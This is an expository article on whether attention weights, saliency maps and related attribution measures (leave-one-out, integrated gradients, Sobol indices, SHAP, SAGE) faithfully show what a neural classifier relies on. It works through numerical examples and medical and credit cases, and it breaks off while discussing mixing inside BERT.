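# Whether attention weights and saliency maps show which features a neural classifier relies on

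## What an importance score claims about a classifier

Attention weights and saliency maps are two kinds of importance score, numbers that researchers assign to the parts of an input to explain a neural network's output. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using parameters learned from examples. Nobody wrote rules for it, so nobody can look up why it produced a particular output. Importance scores are meant to show, as a picture or a list, which words, pixels or table columns mattered. Since the late 2010s, researchers have disputed whether the scores identify what the network actually used.

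A neural classifier is a function that takes features as input and outputs a number for each class, called the class score. A feature is one unit of the input that can receive an importance score. The class score may be a probability or the raw value (a logit) from which the network computes the probability.

In a film review, the features are words. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes a review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The paper's network scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). In a hip radiograph, the features are pixels or small image patches, and the class score might be the probability of a fracture. In a loan application, the features are the columns of a table, such as income and length of credit history. The class score is the probability that the applicant will default, and the lender refuses the loan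 if it exceeds a threshold.

Many text classifiers contain an attention layer. The network first converts each word into a list of numbers, its internal representation. The attention layer forms a weighted average of these lists, and the rest of the network computes the class scores from that average. The attention weight of a position is its share in the average, so each weight lies between 0 and 1 and all the weights add up to 1. The network already computes these weights when it classifies a text, so making a heatmap only requires colouring each word by its weight. In the film review the word "waste" stands out, and Jain and Wallace remark that it is tempting to conclude that this word was largely responsible for the negative score.

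Saliency maps come from image classification, but the method works for any differentiable network. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of one class. They measured how strongly the score would respond to a very small change in each pixel, and displayed the results as a second image of the same size. One backward pass through the network computes the values for all pixels. Later methods smooth, average or rescale these values, often to get a cleaner picture.

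Attention weights and saliency scores usually come with the same claim, that a high score marks a feature the model relied on for its prediction. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) notes that anyone who interprets a classifier by its attention weights assumes that the weight on a word faithfully measures how important that word was to the decision. This claim is imprecise because "important" can have several mathematical meanings, and even the question a map is meant to answer may be unclear. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a husky. Fur texture may explain why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose a dog over a cat, and a map that highlights fur doesn't show which of the two choices it explains.

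### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For a classifier, "reasoning" need only mean the computation that turns features into a class score.

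Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to find tumours. Most of the patients with tumours went through one scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of every image, and the classifier's tumour score comes to depend on that mark. For a new patient, the heatmap highlights the tumour. The map is highly plausible, because a radiologist would point to the same place. It is also unfaithful, because covering the tumour doesn't change the score, while erasing the mark makes it drop sharply. The error does no visible harm until the hospital buys a new scanner that doesn't print the mark.

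*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a fracture classifier trained on 17,587 hip radiographs. It reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a hip with a fracture, gets a higher class score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The same kind of network could also identify the scanner model from the radiograph, with an AUROC of 1.00, and most of the patient and hospital variables that the team examined were associated with fracture. The team therefore built test sets in which the fractured and healthy hips were matched on some or all of these variables. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUROC (0.76). Matching on all the patient variables,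 which included recent falls and pain, lowered it to 0.67, and also matching on hospital variables such as the scanner lowered it to 0.52, which is close to chance.

That experiment shows, without a heatmap, what the classifier depended on across a whole population. Not all fracture classifiers behave this way. When Badgeley and colleagues tested another group's model with a similar procedure, but with fewer variables to match, its AUROC stayed at 0.99.

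A map can also highlight the correct region of an image when the classifier relies on the wrong feature within that region. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in medical image classifiers, raises this possibility for glaucoma detection from photographs of the back of the eye. For skin-cancer images, *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) recommends disregarding a prediction if the map highlights the dark corners of the photograph, but does not accept a map that highlights the lesion as sufficient evidence that the network learned anything clinically meaningful.

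Even that rule assumes that the model used the highlighted corner. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira et al., 2026) tested this assumption with photographs of cats and dogs, some of which carried a translucent watermark. One classifier was trained on images where the watermark was more common on dogs, and it learned to use the watermark. Its AUROC was 0.92 on test images with a similar imbalance and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on both animals. A second classifier, trained with the watermark equally common on both, scored 0.89 on both test sets, so it did not depend on the watermark to tell cats from dogs. All five explanation methods highlighted the watermark about equally strongly for both classifiers. The second classifier is the reverse of the tumour case, because its heatmaps highlight a conspicuous artefact that it relies on little or not at all.

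The difference matters to developers, who use heatmaps to look for spurious cues, features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it works by recognising a hospital's tag on the radiograph. In a trial with 200 participants, none of the explanations tested helped people who had not been warned of the cue. The difference also matters to clinicians, because saliency maps are offered as a safeguard for medical image classifiers (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*). It matters to people refused credit as well, because American lenders must tell them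 the principal reasons for the refusal. The official interpretation of the rule requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). In all these settings, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may well be worse than none, because the person who receives it has no reason to doubt it.

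### Leave-one-out and rank correlation

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier needs a feature is to remove it. Leave-one-out scoring removes one feature at a time, runs the classifier again, and records how much the class score changes. If the film review scores 0.01 with the word "waste" and 0.20 without it, "waste" gets a leave-one-out score of 0.19. The experimenter can simply delete a word, but must replace a pixel or a table column with a baseline, such as black or the column's average value. The result depends on which baseline the experimenter chooses.

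Leave-one-out can miss features that a classifier relies on when those features are redundant. If a review contains both "waste" and "awful", and either word alone is enough for a negative prediction, then removing just one of them changes nothing. Both words get an importance score near zero, even though removing both would change the prediction.

Researchers often compare two sets of scores for the same input by how they rank the features, ignoring the sizes of the scores. Rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if there is no agreement, and below 0 if one tends to reverse the other. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ (tau), a rank correlation that compares the features in pairs. For example, attention might rank four words as "waste", "time", "movie", "the", while leave-one-out ranks them as "waste", "movie", "time", "the". Five of the six pairs are in the same order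 in both lists and one is not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A high τ between attention and leave-one-out would mean that the two methods agree, not that either is right, and a low τ would not show which is wrong. Jain and Wallace concede that measures like leave-one-out are not sufficient to interpret a network, but they use them because the meaning of a leave-one-out score is at least clear.

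### Why faithfulness has no answer key

There is no list of the features a model really relied on against which to check an importance score. A developer can print every parameter and every intermediate value, but practically every feature takes part in the computation, and nothing in the printout separates the features the model relied on from the others. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* had no such list to check its maps against. Simonyan and colleagues expected the high-scoring pixels to coincide with the object in the picture, and they entered the maps in a competition for locating objects, where the error rate was 46.4 per cent. That was respectable for a network that had never been trained on the positions of objects, but it measures agreement with boxes that people had drawn. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would do badly on this measure.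 Maps from SmoothGrad, a saliency method from 2017, were judged by eye because "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation", as quoted by Chaszczewicz (2023) in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation shows what a model relied on, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Labels that people mark in advance, such as the words that ought to decide how a review is classified, record what the model should use, but a good explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. Tutek and Šnajder define a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind a decision, but they then formalize it with a hypothetical oracle that sorts words into relevant and irrelevant by a human reader's judgement, which is a standard of plausibility rather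 than faithfulness.

Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions also doesn't show whether they identify the features a classifier relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and they would make better decisions even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the prediction.

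Testing an importance score requires a measurable substitute for the model's real reliance. Jacovi and Goldberg sort the tests by the assumption each one needs. Some tests assume that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them identically. Others assume that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. Tests that delete the highest-scoring features and measure how the prediction changes assume that features contribute independently of one another. None of these assumptions is safe. For example, two programs can compute the same function in different ways, and in the phrase "not good" the contribution of "good" depends on "not".

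The substitutes can also contradict each other even when measured correctly. For example, an explanation might name only "waste" in the earlier review, where "waste" and "awful" are each enough for a negative score. Deleting "waste" doesn't change the score, so the explanation fails that test. But it passes the test of deleting everything except "waste", because the score still doesn't change. Shanklin and colleagues, who compare eight such criteria, prove that these two kinds of test can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute the disagreement to the explanation itself, because highlighting a word doesn't show whether the prediction depends on that word or whether the word is enough to support the prediction.

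Researchers can establish at least one feature that a classifier relies on by building the model themselves, planting a cue in its training data and checking that the model responds to it. Chaszczewicz cautions that a method that identifies the planted cue may not do as well on real data.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should establish how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. A method might be good enough for the sentiment of film reviews and useless for question answering. Every explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, so a determined critic will find inputs on which any method goes wrong, and a user learns very little from one more counterexample.

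## Slope, contribution and global sensitivity are different quantities

Two importance scores can rank features differently even though both are correct. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives an example with two investments. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000. An extra dollar in the second investment adds $10 to the final capital, compared with $1.05 for the first. But the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Which score is useful depends on whether someone is deciding where to put the next dollar or asking where the final capital came from.

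The return per dollar is a slope, and the total is a contribution. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" and contributions "global", but both describe a single input, and most other researchers use "global" only for statements about a whole population of inputs. Global sensitivity in that population sense is a separate quantity and can conflict with both.

A small example is enough to separate them. Suppose a classifier computes the class score

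f = x₁·x₂ + 0.1·sin(50·x₃)

and its three features vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The first two features act only through their product. The third adds a ripple that completes about 16 cycles over the range of x₃ but never moves the score more than 0.1 away from the product. Someone wants an explanation for the input (0.9, 0.1, 0), where the score is 0.09.

### Slope and contribution at a single input

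A feature's slope is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the class score changes when that feature alone changes slightly. At this input, the slope of x₁ is x₂ = 0.1, the slope of x₂ is x₁ = 0.9, and the slope of x₃ is 5·cos(50·x₃) = 5. The original kind of saliency map displays the size of each slope, so it would mark x₃ as by far the most important feature.

That is right for tiny changes. But the slope of x₃ falls to zero just past x₃ = 0.03 and is about −5 at 0.06. No change in x₃ can raise the score by more than 0.1, whereas raising x₂ from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.81. Slopes also depend on units. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the slope of income becomes 1,000 times larger, even though the classifier makes the same decisions.

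A contribution is a share of the difference between the class score at the input and the class score at a baseline input. If x̄ is the baseline and Rᵢ the contribution of feature i, then

R₁ + R₂ + R₃ = f(x) − f(x̄).

This property is known as completeness. Integrated gradients, one method with this property, multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline by its average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. On the way from (0, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0), the slope of x₁ rises steadily from 0 to 0.1, so its average is 0.05 and the contribution of x₁ is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The average slope of x₂ is 0.45, so its contribution is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. The third feature is at its baseline and contributes nothing. The contributions add up to 0.09, as completeness requires.

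So x₃ has the largest slope but the smallest contribution. The first two features get equal shares, although x₁ is nine times as large as x₂, because neither adds anything to the score without the other. Leave-one-out instead assigns 0.09 to each of them, because setting either to zero removes their whole product. Together, they are assigned twice the product's value.

Ancona and colleagues prove that leave-one-out and the gradient-based contribution methods they study correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model is linear, in which case the methods all give the same answer. In a nonlinear network, a single number per feature can't capture every interaction. They illustrate this by removing pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order each method ranked them. The classifier's score changed faster at first with the leave-one-out ranking,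 but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They attribute this to many background pixels in the middle of the zero that mattered together, although none mattered much alone.

Contributions also depend on the baseline. With (1, 1, 0) as the baseline, where the score is 1, x₁ contributes −0.055 and x₂ contributes −0.855. x₂ now accounts for nearly all of the drop in score because its value is much further from 1. Neither baseline is the correct one for this function, so the choice depends on which comparison the explanation should make.

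### Sensitivity over a population of inputs

Global sensitivity concerns how much the class score varies over many inputs, and which features cause the variation. The standard measures, Sobol indices, come from the analysis of simulations in physics and engineering. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, set out the underlying decomposition. If the features are independent, the variance of f splits into a part for each feature alone, a part for each pair, a part for each group of three, and so on. The first-order index of a feature is its own part as a share of the whole:

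Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f).

Here E[f | xᵢ] is the average score when xᵢ is fixed and the other features vary. For x₁ this average is always zero, because positive and negative values of x₂ cancel, so the first-order index of x₁ is 0. The same holds for x₂. The variance of the ripple is about 0.005 and that of the product is 1/9, which gives a total of about 0.116, so the first-order index of x₃ is 0.04.

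By this measure x₃ is the only feature that matters at all. The total index gives the opposite picture. It adds up every part of the variance in which a feature takes part, alone or with others, and an equivalent formula is

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | x₋ᵢ)] / Var(f),

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the features except i. The formula holds every other feature fixed and asks how much variance remains when only xᵢ moves. The total indices are 0.96 for x₁, 0.96 for x₂ and 0.04 for x₃. They add up to 1.96 because the variance of the product counts once for each of its two features.

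The gap between the two indices measures how much of a feature's effect comes from interactions with other features. The gap is zero for x₃ and equals the entire total index for x₁, which acts only through interactions. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) therefore recommends the total index for screening, which means finding features that an analyst can safely ignore. A negligible first-order index rules out only direct effects, while a negligible total index also rules out interactions.

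These indices depend on the population as much as a contribution depends on the baseline. If the features ranged from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, values of x₂ would no longer cancel, and the first-order index of x₁ would rise from 0 to about 0.39 even though the function is the same. Fel and colleagues apply Sobol indices to a single photograph. They make many copies of it, fade random regions towards a baseline in each, and compute how much of the variation in the class score each region causes. The population here is the set of altered copies, so the result explains only that image. In a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears had a high total index but a low first-order index, because they affected the score only when an eye was visible.

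Sobol indices ignore whether the predictions are right. Permutation importance takes that into account. An analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each example receives another example's value for that feature, and records how much the loss (the average prediction error) increases:

Pᵢ = E[loss(f(x with xᵢ shuffled), y)] − E[loss(f(x), y)],

where y is the true label. If the labels in the worked example equal f exactly and the loss is the squared error, Pᵢ is twice the variance that the total index attributes to the feature, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. This gives 0.22 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.01 for x₃. But suppose the true label is only x₁·x₂, and the ripple is an error that the classifier picked up in training. Shuffling x₃ then replaces one irrelevant ripple with another, the average error stays the same, and the permutation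 importance of x₃ is zero. The classifier still responds to x₃ exactly as before. Permutation importance can therefore miss a feature that the model relies on to no benefit.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which also uses the loss but divides the credit for interactions. Let v(S) be the reduction in loss when the model receives only the features in the set S, compared with always predicting the average. The value of feature i is then

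φᵢ = (1/d) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|),

where d is the number of features, the sum runs over all sets S without feature i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as S. This is the Shapley value from game theory, the average gain from adding the feature when features arrive in random order. In the example with exact labels, x₁ brings no gain if it arrives before x₂ and a gain of 1/9 if it arrives after, so its SAGE value is 1/18, or 0.056. So is that of x₂, and x₃ gets 0.005. The three add up to the full variance of 0.116. If the ripple is an error, the SAGE value of x₃ becomes −0.005, because access to x₃ makes the predictions worse.

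Retraining a model without each feature in turn misses redundant features, as leave-one-out does, whereas Covert and colleagues show that SAGE gives two perfectly correlated features equal credit. But if the missing features are averaged over the values that usually accompany the known ones, a feature the model never uses can get credit for the information it carries about the others. Covert and colleagues' practical algorithm draws the missing values independently of the known ones, and they note that this brings the scores closer to the model's mechanism and further from the information in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that no global Shapley score automatically shows which features to keep, since the best subset depends on what the subset must achieve.

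| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Contribution from a zero baseline | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out from a zero baseline | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Permutation importance (exact labels) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| SAGE value (exact labels) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.005 |

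All the numbers in the table are correct, but x₃ ranks first in two rows and last in the other five. The slopes are the right quantity for an attacker who wants to change the score with an imperceptible alteration. An engineer who wants to drop a column should use the total indices, which make x₃ the obvious candidate. A claim that the classifier "relies on" x₃ can't be tested until someone says which of these quantities it refers to.

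### When local scores can be averaged

It seems natural to get a global score by averaging local ones over many examples, but the signs get in the way. For any input in the worked example, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ from a zero baseline are both x₁·x₂/2. Half the inputs make this positive and half make it negative, so the average is exactly zero for the two features that produce 96 per cent of the variance. (The contribution of x₃ also averages to zero, because the ripple is symmetrical.)

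The usual way to stop positive and negative values from cancelling is to average their absolute values. In *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) describe the same fix for the older Morris method, which averages the effects of finite steps in each input and originally had the same problem. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) lets the user sum either signed or absolute saliency scores over time before averaging them over samples.

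Averaging absolute values prevents cancellation, but the result is still not a share of the variance. In the example, the mean absolute contributions are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.064, so the first feature seems about twice as important as the third, but its total Sobol index is 22 times as large. Absolute values also remove the direction of effects. *φ-Table* (2025) criticises the common ranking by average magnitude for omitting direction, uncertainty and stability. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measured a related loss of information for components inside a network instead of input features. On 100 sentences, scores computed for each sentence predicted the direction of a component's effect better than averaged scores did. They also seemed to predict the size of the effect better, but this advantage disappeared when only components active in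 the sentence were compared.

Much of this averaging uses SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. SHAP simulates a missing feature by drawing its value from the data, so it measures contributions from the average prediction. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a small mean absolute SHAP value does not guarantee that a feature can be safely discarded. In their counterexample, all the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The function varies with the first feature along the ring, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it, so its mean absolute SHAP value is also zero.

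The counterexample works because SHAP combines feature values from different examples, and many of the combinations lie off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues choose the function's values there to cancel the first feature's effect in the SHAP formula. To fix this, they propose shuffling each column independently and averaging the absolute SHAP values computed on the shuffled data, which include the off-ring combinations. They prove that a feature whose SHAP value is zero throughout this larger region has no effect on the function there, and that if the average is small, removing the feature has only a small effect. In the worked example the features are already independent, so shuffling would change nothing.

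A plain signed average is exactly right in one case. Covert and colleagues show that if SHAP values are computed for the loss on each example instead of the class score, their average over examples equals the SAGE value. A feature that raises the score on one example and lowers it on another can reduce the error both times, so its two contributions to accuracy add up instead of cancelling. The equality holds because Shapley values are linear, so the Shapley value of an average is the average of the Shapley values. Nothing similar connects averaged contributions to Sobol indices.

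### Squared slopes as a bound on the total index

Averaging slopes has the same problem with signs, and squaring them is the standard solution. The result is the derivative-based global sensitivity measure:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²].

It is cheap to compute, because a single backward pass gives all the slopes. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, explain how it relates to the total Sobol index. A Poincaré inequality states that a function with small slopes can't vary much. For any function g of one variable whose average is zero,

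E[g²] ≤ C · E[(g′)²],

where the constant C depends only on the distribution of the variable. To apply it, take all the parts of f that involve xᵢ and hold the other features fixed. The variance of these parts is at most C times their mean squared slope. Averaging over the other features and dividing by the variance of f gives

Tᵢ ≤ C · νᵢ / Var(f).

For a uniform variable on [−1, 1], C is 4/π², or about 0.405. The mean squared slope is 1/3 for x₁ and about 12.4 for x₃, which gives bounds of 1.16 and 43 on their total indices. A total index can never exceed 1, so neither bound adds information. But 1.16 is close to the true value of 0.96, while 43 is about a thousand times the true value of 0.04.

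The difference comes from the shape of the function. The inequality is exact for half a wave spanning the interval and nearly exact for a straight line, and f is linear in x₁. A fast ripple has steep slopes throughout the interval but never gets far from its average. An analyst screening by squared slopes can therefore ignore a feature whose bound is below, say, 5 per cent, but a high bound is not evidence that the feature matters. The third feature's true total index is below 5 per cent, although its bound is above that threshold.

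*Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) proves the inequality for a much wider class of distributions than the uniform and normal ones for which it was known. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) adds lower bounds and reports that the lower and upper bounds together usually give a good practical estimate of the total index. *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) tightens the upper bound by weighting slopes differently across a feature's range. In the worked example, weighting each squared slope by 1 − xᵢ² (with a new constant of 1/2) makes the bound for x₁ exact, at 0.96, but lowers the bound for x₃ only from 43 to about 36.

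The weakness also appears in practice. Sadeghi and Matwin trained a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 99 per cent accuracy and ranked the 784 pixels by several global measures. They then tested how well digits could be classified from the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels. The total Sobol index and the Morris measures separated useful pixels from useless ones best, while the squared-slope measure gave inconsistent results. This is a single comparison on an easy task, but it agrees with what one would expect from the inequality.

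### Attempts to join the two levels

Some methods for explaining a single prediction use the whole population, so local and global explanations are less distinct than their names suggest. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) argue in *VARSHAP* that this dependence on the population is a flaw in SHAP. They simulated three groups of patients with two features and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of the first group. In one dataset, all groups followed the rule y = x₁ + 0.2·x₂. In the other, the third group followed y = x₁ − 0.05·x₁·x₂. The prediction rule around the chosen patient was the same in both datasets, but the SHAP score of x₂ changed from positive to negative.

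SHAP measures why a prediction differs from the average prediction, so its scores can change when a change in the third group shifts that average. This is a flaw if the user instead wants to know how the model behaves near this patient, which VARSHAP is designed to measure. VARSHAP adds random noise to the features around the input and scores each feature by how much the variance of the output shrinks when that feature is held fixed, averaged over sets of the other features as in Shapley values.

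VARSHAP still requires a choice between slope and contribution, as the worked example shows. With very small noise, its scores are proportional to the squared slopes, 0.01, 0.81 and 25, so x₃ comes first. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the sizes of the scores are about 0.001, 0.033 and 0.005, so x₂ comes first and x₁ last. The ranking therefore depends on the width of the noise, just as the ranking by contribution depended on the baseline. In Gajewski and colleagues' benchmark, VARSHAP had the best average rank (3.39, against 3.74 for SHAP) because of its results on measures of stability and simplicity. On the six measures of faithfulness, SHAP came first on three and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, came first on the other three.

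Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, criticize SHAP on similar grounds and look for a measure between local and global importance. Their example is a model that computes x₁ + x₂ when a feature x₆ is negative and x₃ + x₄ when it is positive. For an input with a negative x₆, the model adds only x₁ and x₂. SHAP still gives credit to x₃ and x₄, because it simulates the absence of x₆ by drawing other values for it, and when those values are positive the model computes x₃ + x₄.

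R-LOCO begins with a global technique, leaving out a feature and measuring the loss of accuracy. It records this loss for each example and feature, groups examples with similar patterns of losses, and gives each example the average scores of its group. On the switch model, the active half used 97 per cent of the features that R-LOCO ranked highest, compared with 41 per cent for SHAP and 53 per cent for LIME. On a harder model with products of features, the figures were 67 per cent for R-LOCO and 44 per cent for both SHAP and LIME. The test counts a feature as important only if the active formula contains it. R-LOCO was built for this definition, whereas SHAP uses a different one.

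R-LOCO handles products poorly for another reason. Amoukou and Brunel concede that it can't separate the two regimes of x₂·sign(x₁), where the effect of x₂ reverses with the sign of x₁, because the squared losses are identical in both. They propose adding the signed change in the prediction to each example's pattern, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. The inputs (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) belong to different regimes but have the same output, −0.5, and the same extended pattern. In the worked example, too, x₁ and x₂ always get the same loss, so R-LOCO would rate them equally at every input, even where their slopes are 0.1 and 0.9.

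Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, observe that it would be confusing if age were crucial to a loan model overall but irrelevant to its decision on every applicant. To keep the global and local levels consistent, they require the global value of every set of features to be the average of its local values, and the global importance of every feature to be the average of its local importance. They prove that these two requirements are incompatible with MCI, a score that rates a feature by the largest gain it brings to any set of other features.

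A feature's global score can be lower than the average of its local scores, because a local score is the feature's largest gain for one applicant, while the global score is its largest average gain across applicants. Suppose that for half the applicants, age adds 1 when it is the only feature and nothing when income is also known, and that for the other half, it adds nothing alone and 1 when income is also known. The largest gain is 1 for every applicant, so the local scores average 1. But averaged over all applicants, age adds 0.5 whether or not income is known, so its global score is 0.5.

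The theorem still allows some consistent links. Shapley values, such as SAGE, meet both requirements because they are linear. But they divide credit between features that carry the same information. If a lender's table contains the same income figure in two columns, a Shapley score measured on the data gives each column half the credit for income, whereas MCI, by design, gives each column full credit.

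## What an attention weight measures inside the network

An attention weight is one of many factors in a deep network that determine how much an input contributes to the output. It is not the contribution itself, or the slope of the output with respect to that input.

Most recent text classifiers, and many image classifiers, are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which mixes information between positions by attention and then processes every position separately. Each position starts with one token, which is a word, part of a word or an image patch. BERT, a widely studied text model, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are copies of the attention computation with their own parameters. The input also contains an artificial classification token, and the network computes the class scores from the final representation at that token's position.

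### From query-key scores to the class score

Let xⱼ be the internal representation at position j. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query qⱼ, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. To update position i, the head compares that position's query with every key and turns the results into weights with the softmax function:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d,

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),

where d is the length of the key. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum

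yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·uⱼ,

where uⱼ is the value vector after multiplication by one more learned matrix. Queries and keys determine how much of each value enters the sum, while separate parameters determine what the value contains. An attention heatmap shows α and leaves out u.

Suppose a network has one layer and one head, and the class score is a linear function of the head's output. Two tokens have query-key scores of 2.2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the tokens' values add 0.1 and 3.0 to the class score per unit of weight, the tokens contribute 0.09 and 0.30. The first token has nine times the weight of the second but contributes less than a third as much.

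Leave-one-out gives another answer again. When the first token is absent, the second gets all the weight and the score rises to 3.0. Without the second token, the score falls to 0.1. The leave-one-out scores are therefore −2.61 and 0.29. The first token makes a small positive contribution, yet its presence holds the score down, because it takes weight away from a token with a much larger value. If cⱼ is the effect of token j per unit of weight and f is the class score, the general formula for this network is

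LOOⱼ = αⱼ·(cⱼ − f) / (1 − αⱼ).

Deleting a token changes nothing if its value equals the weighted average, however large its weight.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive the exact gradient for a one-layer classifier of this kind with any number of heads. For a single head, it amounts to

df = Σⱼ αⱼ·dcⱼ + Σⱼ αⱼ·(cⱼ − f)·dsⱼ.

The first sum comes from changes in the values and the second from changes in the query-key scores. In the example, the coefficients in the second sum are −0.261 and 0.261, because raising either token's query-key score lowers the other's attention weight. The attention weight multiplies both terms, and Lopardo and colleagues point out that this partly explains why attention correlates with gradients. But the sign comes from the values and the final layer, not from the weight.

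They also derive an approximate formula for LIME in the same network. A word's LIME score is about 1.5 times the difference between its contribution and that of the placeholder that replaces it. A word with a high attention weight can therefore get a LIME score near zero if the placeholder contributes as much. The LIME formula holds for long documents in which every word is different, and neither formula covers networks with several layers.

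### Large weights on short vectors

The simplest repair puts the missing value vector back. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score a token by the length of the vector it adds to the output:

‖αᵢⱼ·uⱼ‖ = αᵢⱼ·‖uⱼ‖.

In the two-token example this gives 0.09 and 0.30, so the second token now ranks first.

BERT's heads often put large weights on the separator, an artificial token that marks the end of a passage, and on full stops and commas. Earlier researchers had found that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and found that a token's attention weight and the length of the vector it multiplies tend to cancel out. Their rank correlation was −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for full stops and commas, but only −0.06 for other tokens. Since a head's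 weights must add up to 1, it can't give every token a small weight when there is little to add, but it can put a large weight on a very short vector, which has almost the same effect as no attention.

Common words also have shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank, counted from the most common word, had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but 0.06 with its attention weight. A heatmap of raw weights would not show that these shorter vectors reduce the contribution of common words.

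However, a norm has no sign. If the second token's value subtracted 3.0 per unit of weight instead of adding it, the norm of its weighted value would still be 0.30. A long vector can also point in a direction that has no effect on the class score. Value norms therefore account for the size of each token's contribution within one attention layer, but they don't show whether the token supports the prediction.

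### Mixed representations and residual connections

Above the first layer, the representation at each position combines information from multiple tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT by computing how strongly each position's representation responds to a small change in each input token. The position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of the total response after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30 per cent of positions.

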